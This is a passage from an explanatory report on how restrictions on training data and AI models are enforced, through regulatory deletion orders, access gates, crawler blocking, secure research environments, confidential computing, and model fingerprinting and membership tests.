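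NIH's stated concern is that a model might disclose the data. If the start-up's medical notes had come from NIH under these terms, the start-up could not have put the model in an app or posted it for other diabetes researchers. These terms are stricter than carrying over the consent code, because they exclude people whose research the patients agreed to. Nobody needs to measure how much a model has memorised, but harmless models are restricted along with those that disclose data, and another laboratory that wants to test a published model has to get approval for the data first.

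NIH described the limits as lasting until it issued further guidance. In May 2025, it asked how developers could prevent leaks while still encouraging innovation (*Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). That December, in its proposed controlled-access policy, NIH (2025) considered the related case of imputation servers, which fill in gaps in a person's genetic data by comparing them with a reference panel of other people's genomes. It asked whether approved users should be able to run such servers with controlled data if they protect the panel from attack and a federal agency funds or operates the server. Outsiders could then use results derived from the data without receiving the data, and a hosted model could work in much the same way.

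The 2025 rule is clear, but NIH would struggle to notice if a researcher kept a copy of the weights after closing a project.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, has sometimes responded to data misuse by making the company destroy what it built with the data. According to the FTC, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on. For most users, however, it was on automatically and they could not turn it off. The FTC also said that the company kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. In the 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' pictures.

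Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the agency had previously let companies keep algorithms that got much of their value from improperly obtained data. In his statement, quoted by the World Privacy Forum, he said Everalbum had to delete technologies "enhanced by any improperly obtained photos". This is a pure form of the strictest-condition rule, since a single photo could require a model to be deleted. The requirement is easier to defend as a penalty for deceiving people than as a rule for developers who trusted a wrong label.

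WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo marketed a weight-loss app to children as young as eight and collected their information without their parents' permission. In March 2022 the companies agreed to delete the data, destroy any algorithms derived from it and pay $1.5 million, according to the FTC. The requirement to destroy algorithms may have had little effect, because the FTC never alleged that Kurbo had trained any with the data, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). By January 2025 the FTC listed four more cases with the same remedy, against Avast, Edmodo, Ring and Amazon (over its Alexa voice assistant).

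To get one of these orders, the agency only needs to show that the company obtained, used or kept the data unlawfully. The order doesn't depend on whether the weights contain the data, who owns copyright in them, or whether anyone accepted a licence. The orders also give companies a reason to keep better records. One expert told CyberScoop that a company that can't say which data went into which model may have to delete more than it otherwise would. But an order binds only the company that receives it. If Everalbum had published its weights, people who had downloaded them could have kept using them.

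The FTC has since become more reluctant to order deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) reports that Commissioner Mark Meador said in March 2026 that deleting data and algorithms is among "the more extreme measures", though he did not rule it out. It also reports that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy required no deletion. According to Hogan Lovells, the White House's AI Action Plan directs the agency to review old orders that burden AI innovation. The agency has already set aside one against the AI company Rytr, although that case concerned what the product could do rather than the data behind it.

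On the day Meador spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid. According to the FTC, OkCupid had given nearly three million user photos to an outside company, Clarifai, without any contractual limits on their use. Clarifai used them to train face recognition models in 2014. The settlement bars OkCupid from misrepresenting its privacy practices but doesn't require anyone to delete anything. The FTC did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, but the company told a member of Congress in April that it had deleted the models, and certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) links the deletions to the settlement and the criticism that followed. By then, twelve years had passed since Clarifai received the photos, and it did not say how many models it had deleted or how long they had been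 in use.

In January 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay to destroy a model it had built with data from the payment company Kakao Pay, and fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won ($4.2 million) (PIPC, 2025). The model scored how likely customers of Apple's App Store were to have enough money for their purchases. Kakao Pay's daily transfers of user details to Alipay from 2019 to 2024 covered about 40 million people, most of whom didn't use Kakao Pay on Apple devices.

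Kakao Pay sued to overturn its penalty and lost in June 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the Seoul Administrative Court found users had agreed to the use of their data for identification, authentication and billing, but not for the scoring. The court did not review the order against Alipay.

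## Restrictions enforced by technical means

By the time a regulator orders a company to delete a model, the company has often used it for years. Data owners and developers can also use technology to prevent some uses or to collect evidence of them afterwards. Each method can enforce only restrictions that depend on facts it can detect, and software can't detect the purpose of a use.

### Checking who gets a copy

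The simplest control is a gated download, in which a hosting site withholds a file until the applicant accepts the terms or the owner approves the request. If the hospital gated its eye-scan model, it would know who had downloaded the model and could prove that they had agreed to the licence. The gate no longer controls the file after someone downloads it, as the LLaMA leak showed.

Access gates have become better at verifying identity. AnVIL, NIH's platform for genomic analysis, told researchers who log in with NIH's eRA Commons accounts to switch to Login.gov or ID.me, which both verify users' identities, by 25 March 2026 to keep using its controlled data. This makes it harder to apply under a false name, but it doesn't stop a real researcher from misdescribing a project.

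A researcher often needs data from several repositories, each with its own accounts and approvals. *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (Voisin, Linden and colleagues, 2021) describes a common format for carrying approvals between them. If a committee approves a researcher for the hospital's scans, an issuing service records the approval in a "visa", a small file with a digital signature that no longer matches if anyone alters the contents. When the researcher logs in, a broker gathers visas from the committee, the university and other sources into a single passport. The system that holds the scans checks the visas before it opens the data. Every visa has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it early if, for example, the researcher changes jobs.

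The standard's five kinds of visa record a committee's approval, acceptance of terms, researcher status, role at an institution, and which accounts belong to the same person. These facts come from the committee or the employer, so they are more reliable than an applicant's own statement. But none of them describes the research the committee approved. Bryan Pesta had NIH's approval, so he would have had a valid visa for the Philadelphia data.

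Broad Institute's *Passports for… data and people and agents oh my*, a session at a 2026 GA4GH meeting, invited proposals for visas that represent data use agreements and use restrictions. It also asked whether datasets, research environments and AI agents should have their own passports. A visa for "diabetes research only" would carry the condition reliably from one system to the next, but the receiving system would still have to trust the researcher's stated purpose.

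### Blocking crawlers at the network

A website can refuse a crawler's requests instead of asking it to stay away. Many sites leave this to Cloudflare, whose servers receive each request first and decide whether to pass it on. Cloudflare bases this decision partly on the name the crawler gives and partly on what it observes about the crawler.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) reports a test of the 10,000 most popular websites. Researchers visited each site as an ordinary browser and again under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, and 14% of the sites blocked the crawlers. Only 35 of those 1,433 sites also named the crawlers in robots.txt, so surveys based only on robots.txt miss many sites that block crawlers.

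Blocking a crawler that collects pages for both search and AI training affects both uses. A site that blocks Googlebot, for example, stays out of Google's training data but also drops out of its search results. These mixed-use crawlers account for over 36% of the crawler activity Cloudflare tracks, according to Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear in *Content Independence Day, one year on*.

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that customers who blocked training would soon also block the mixed-use crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, but it dropped the plan before it took effect (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). A new setting blocks crawlers that collect only training data, such as those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It still lets Google, Apple and Microsoft fetch pages, but adds a refusal of training to the site's robots.txt. A stricter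 setting blocks those three companies even for search. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites refuse training, and under 1% refuse search.

In *Say it once*, Lee says a search company should get this treatment only if it respects no-training preferences, lets sites opt out of AI summaries, shows owners which of their pages it made available for training, and shows publicly that refusing training doesn't hurt a site's search results. These conditions give a site owner more than robots.txt alone does. But the list of pages comes from the search company's own records, so for the crawlers that matter most to publishers, a no-training preference still depends on the company keeping its word.

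Crawlers can also hide their identity by posing as human visitors. According to TollBit figures reported by Digiday, 30% of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 went against robots.txt, up from about 13% two quarters earlier. TollBit's *Scraper Audit Tool* describes a test of 14 commercial scraping tools on 30 prominent sites, only three of which stopped every tool. TollBit sells protection against bots, and it counts a tool as successful even if it retrieved only part of an article.

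The three sites relied mainly on server-side paywalls, which send an article only after checking the reader's subscription. Some other paywalls send the full text to everyone and only cover it on the screen. Courts also take the server-side kind of barrier more seriously than robots.txt.

### Charging for each visit

Cloudflare began testing Pay Per Crawl in July 2025. PPC Land's *Cloudflare launches pay per crawl to monetize AI content access* explains that site owners can let a crawler in free, charge it or block it. When a crawler requests a page, the server can reply with the HTTP status code 402, "Payment Required". The crawler's operator accepts the price in a header sent with the request, according to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025).

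A server can fully enforce a requirement to pay before fetching a page, because it can check both the request and the payment. However, the number of visits is a poor measure of what a page is worth to an AI company. Conroy, in *Making AI search smarter*, points out that a company might crawl a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or crawl it repeatedly and never use it.

Cloudflare has therefore started to turn the scheme into Pay Per Use. One partner, the search company Ceramic.ai, lets publishers opt in to being paid when their pages appear in its results. This comes closer to charging for what publishers care about, but the evidence is weaker. Cloudflare can count crawls on its own servers, while it relies on Ceramic to report how often a page appeared. Conroy calls the scheme an experiment.

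### Analysis without a copy

A secure research environment keeps the data where it is and brings the researcher to it, so nobody leaves with a copy. Using the hospital's scans would work roughly like this:

1. A committee approves the project, and the researcher logs in to the hospital's system.
2. The system checks the approval and opens a workspace that can read the scans but can't send them anywhere else.
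3. The researcher runs programs in the workspace, and the system logs the activity.
4. The researcher asks to take out a result, such as a table or a chart. A reviewer checks that it doesn't reveal anything about an individual, and then releases it.

NIH's cloud platforms apply this principle in different ways. Dahlquist and colleagues found in 2021 that BioData Catalyst, which serves heart, lung and blood research, did not allow downloads of controlled data about individual participants. All of Us relied partly on a rule against taking screenshots, which software can't reliably enforce.

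The environment can check directly who is working, on which data and with which programs. It can also enforce geographical limits. For data that may not leave a country, Voisin and colleagues describe running the analysis on computers there and exporting only the results.

Restrictions on purpose are harder to enforce by technical means. Two researchers might calculate average test scores for different ancestry groups, one to look for bias in the test and the other to argue that some groups are less intelligent. Their programs and the resulting tables could be identical. A reviewer who looks only for privacy problems would release the table to both, since it identifies nobody.

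Unlike a download, however, the review means that a reviewer could compare each result with the approved request before releasing it. If NIH had worked this way, someone could have questioned Pesta's polygenic-score results before he published them. The check would still depend on a person's judgement, and it would add to the workload of committees that are already struggling with applications.

Model weights are difficult to check before export. A reviewer can see that a table includes a category with only one patient, but can't tell from millions of weights whether a model has memorised a scan. The hospital could test the model for memorised data, though the test might miss some, or keep the weights inside the environment and let outsiders query the model.

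### Proof of which program ran

Confidential computing is for a data owner who doesn't control the computer. Suppose a company wants to train a model on the hospital's scans using its own servers. Some recent processors can keep a program and its data in a protected area of memory that even the server's administrator can't read. A typical exchange has five steps:

1. The hospital reviews the company's training program and encrypts the scans.
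2. The company loads the program into the protected area.
3. The processor calculates a hash of the program, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. It signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program it reviewed. If both are right, it sends the key that decrypts the scans directly to the protected area.
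5. The program trains the model and releases only the outputs that its code specifies.

The hospital can now enforce "only this program" using evidence from the processor rather than from the company. It still has to trust the processor's manufacturer and understand the program well enough to notice a line that copies out the scans. The protection also assumes that nobody tampers with the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server extract signing keys using equipment worth less than $1,000. With such a key, a company could produce a valid-looking proof for a program that never ran in the protected area.

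Even with perfect hardware, the hospital could not enforce "only for diabetes care". Suppose the approved program estimates a patient's risk of diabetes from one scan. A clinic could use the score to offer treatment, and an insurer could use it to refuse cover. In both cases the same program processes the same scan, so checking the program's hash would not distinguish the two uses.

A program can enforce a condition about anything it receives, such as the coordinates in the weather-model licence or the number of questions each user sends. If a condition depends on the user's purpose, the program can only ask the user to declare that purpose.

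### Recognising a model inside a product

If prevention fails, the owner needs evidence such as a model fingerprint, a feature that identifies a model even after someone renames it. *ForgetMark* (2026) divides existing fingerprinting methods into two families. One uses patterns in the weights or in the model's internal activity, which often requires access that a rival won't give. The other trains the model to give planted answers to secret questions. *EditMF* (2025) describes the usual check, in which the publisher asks the suspect model those questions and counts the planted answers it gives.

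Reported success rates are high. *ForgetMark*, whose method trains the model to forget chosen information, reports verifying ownership of 100% of the models that carried its fingerprint. A court would also want to know how often the test would wrongly flag an unrelated model. Suppose the publisher asks ten secret questions and requires at least five planted answers. If an unrelated model gives each planted answer 1% of the time, the test wrongly flags it about once in 40 million attempts. If the answers are natural enough that it gives each one 20% of the time, the test wrongly flags it about once in 30 attempts.

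Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Construction to Injection* that a fingerprint triggered by ordinary-sounding questions can be set off by accident, while one triggered by gibberish is easier for a suspect to notice and filter out. They propose questions that mix languages. Later changes to a model can also weaken a fingerprint. *EverTracer* (2025) reports a method that held up in many tests, but leaves open whether the method would survive techniques designed to erase fingerprints. The method also requires access to the probabilities behind a model's words, which many commercial products don't show.

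*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that some fingerprints could let a dishonest publisher claim someone else's model. The publisher could search for questions that its own model and an unrelated one happen to answer alike, then present those answers as a fingerprint. Publishers could guard against this by depositing their secret questions and answers with a third party before releasing a model.

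A watermark identifies a model's output instead of the model. In a common design, the software that picks each word slightly favours a secret half of the vocabulary, which changes with each word. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 favoured words, and the chance of it containing 140 or more is less than one in 100 million. The result is much less certain for short or heavily edited passages. Because the software adds the watermark in this design, the output has none if the user runs the weights with different software.

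### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Models tend to predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text they were not trained on. A membership test uses this difference by measuring how well the model predicts a text. Stronger versions compare the result with those of reference models that did and did not train on the text.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion weights to measure how well tests can detect whether a text was in a model's training data. The score is the chance that a random training text ranks above a random text from outside the training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For models trained with a single pass over their data, as is common in large training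 runs, scores ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. In one experiment, training a small model on half as much text for two passes raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744.

The testers knew each model's design and could train 128 reference models on data from the same source. A newspaper that suspects a commercial developer usually has neither advantage.

Fine-tuning uses smaller datasets, often passes over them several times, and leaves clearer traces. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average score of 0.826 for its test across six datasets. But when the test could wrongly flag only 1% of texts from outside the training data, it caught 19.8% of the training texts in one dataset. When the limit was 0.1%, it caught 2.6% in another.

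Suppose a newspaper tests 1,000 articles at the 1% setting, and a developer had used 50 of them. The test would flag about 10 of the 50, but also about 10 of the other 950. About half the flagged articles would be false alarms, so a flag would barely meet the usual civil standard of "more likely than not".

The evidence is much stronger for a whole collection. If the developer had used none of the 1,000 articles, the test would flag about 10, and if it had used all of them, about 198. Chance can't explain a gap that large, provided the 1% false alarm rate holds for this newspaper's articles. To check that rate, the newspaper would need similar articles that the developer could not have had, such as unpublished drafts from the same years. Hayes and colleagues criticise studies that compared older texts with ones written after a model's training ended, because the two groups also differ in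 other ways.

| Evidence | What it could help to prove in a licence dispute | What would still be in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Planted fingerprint | The product uses the model or a descendant of it | Whether the user accepted the licence, and what the product is for |
| Watermark | The model wrote a particular text | Who ran the model |
| Membership test on one text | Very little on its own | Whether the result is a false alarm |
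| Membership test on a large collection | The developer trained on the collection | Whether it needed permission, and for what purpose it trained |

A fingerprint would be very useful against a company that hides which model it uses, as in the argument over Cursor and Kimi, where users had to rely on stray references. A fingerprint would help the hospital less against the insurer, whose system doesn't take questions from the public. The hospital would need a court order to run the test, and with a court order it could ask for the insurer's records instead. A newspaper that obtained a developer's training records in a lawsuit would also have better evidence than any membership test could provide.

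### Copies outside the developer's reach

A file of weights contains numbers and no program that could check for permission. A developer's checks on a hosted model run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a copy on someone else's machine. Revoking a licence or a visa doesn't affect the file either.

Researchers are trying to make released weights resist modification, but no method has yet proved reliable against a determined person who has the file. A developer that wants to keep control can host the model itself, as OpenAI does. It could also distribute encrypted weights that run only in a processor's protected area, but this would exclude anyone who lacks suitable hardware or wants to change the model. Neither approach is an open release in the usual sense.

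### What stronger control costs

Technical restrictions can hurt the publishers that use them. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, found that weekly visits to large newspapers fell by about 7% within six weeks of the newspapers blocking AI crawlers in robots.txt. A less precise estimate from a panel of US households showed a similar fall, so the drop was probably not just a loss of bot traffic. Zhao and Berman think the most likely explanation is that chatbots mentioned those newspapers less often. Some publishers later removed the block. The study covers the period before Google added AI summaries to its search results in May 2024, so the effect may be different now.

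Identity systems favour people affiliated with institutions. In a GA4GH Passport, an employer typically vouches for a researcher's status and role, so a retired or independent researcher may have nobody to do it. Cloudflare is developing similar checks for automated visitors. In *Your site, your rules*, Lee and Becker concede that trust may not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

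Shared platforms can also discourage use restrictions. Dahlquist and colleagues found that Kids First, NIH's platform for childhood cancer and birth defects, gave lower priority to datasets whose participants had agreed only to research on a specific disease. A platform is more useful when researchers can combine all its data, but data from participants who want to give only narrow consent may be left out.

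These systems also give a few companies a lot of power. Cloudflare decides which bots count as "Verified", and Lee and Becker call losing that status across more than 20% of web domains "a deterrent with teeth". This power may make crawlers behave better than robots.txt has. But Cloudflare designed and then abandoned a rule that could have removed many sites from Google's results, and the site owners had no vote on either decision.

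Web archives are among the services most likely to lose access to sites. Reddit began blocking most of the Internet Archive's access in August 2025, saying that AI companies had taken Reddit pages from the archive. Cloudflare's July 2026 list of eleven kinds of bot behaviour has no category for archiving or academic research. Lee and Becker also write that bots that reproduce content in full cannot be Verified, and web archives do this. Unless Cloudflare makes an exception, this rule against AI companies that republish articles would also exclude libraries that preserve them.

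This affects research on the restrictions themselves. Zhao and Berman used the HTTP Archive's old copies of robots.txt to find when each newspaper started blocking AI crawlers, and the Internet Archive's records to see whether newspapers were publishing more pages. If sites block archives along with AI companies, that study will be much harder to repeat for the years after 2024.
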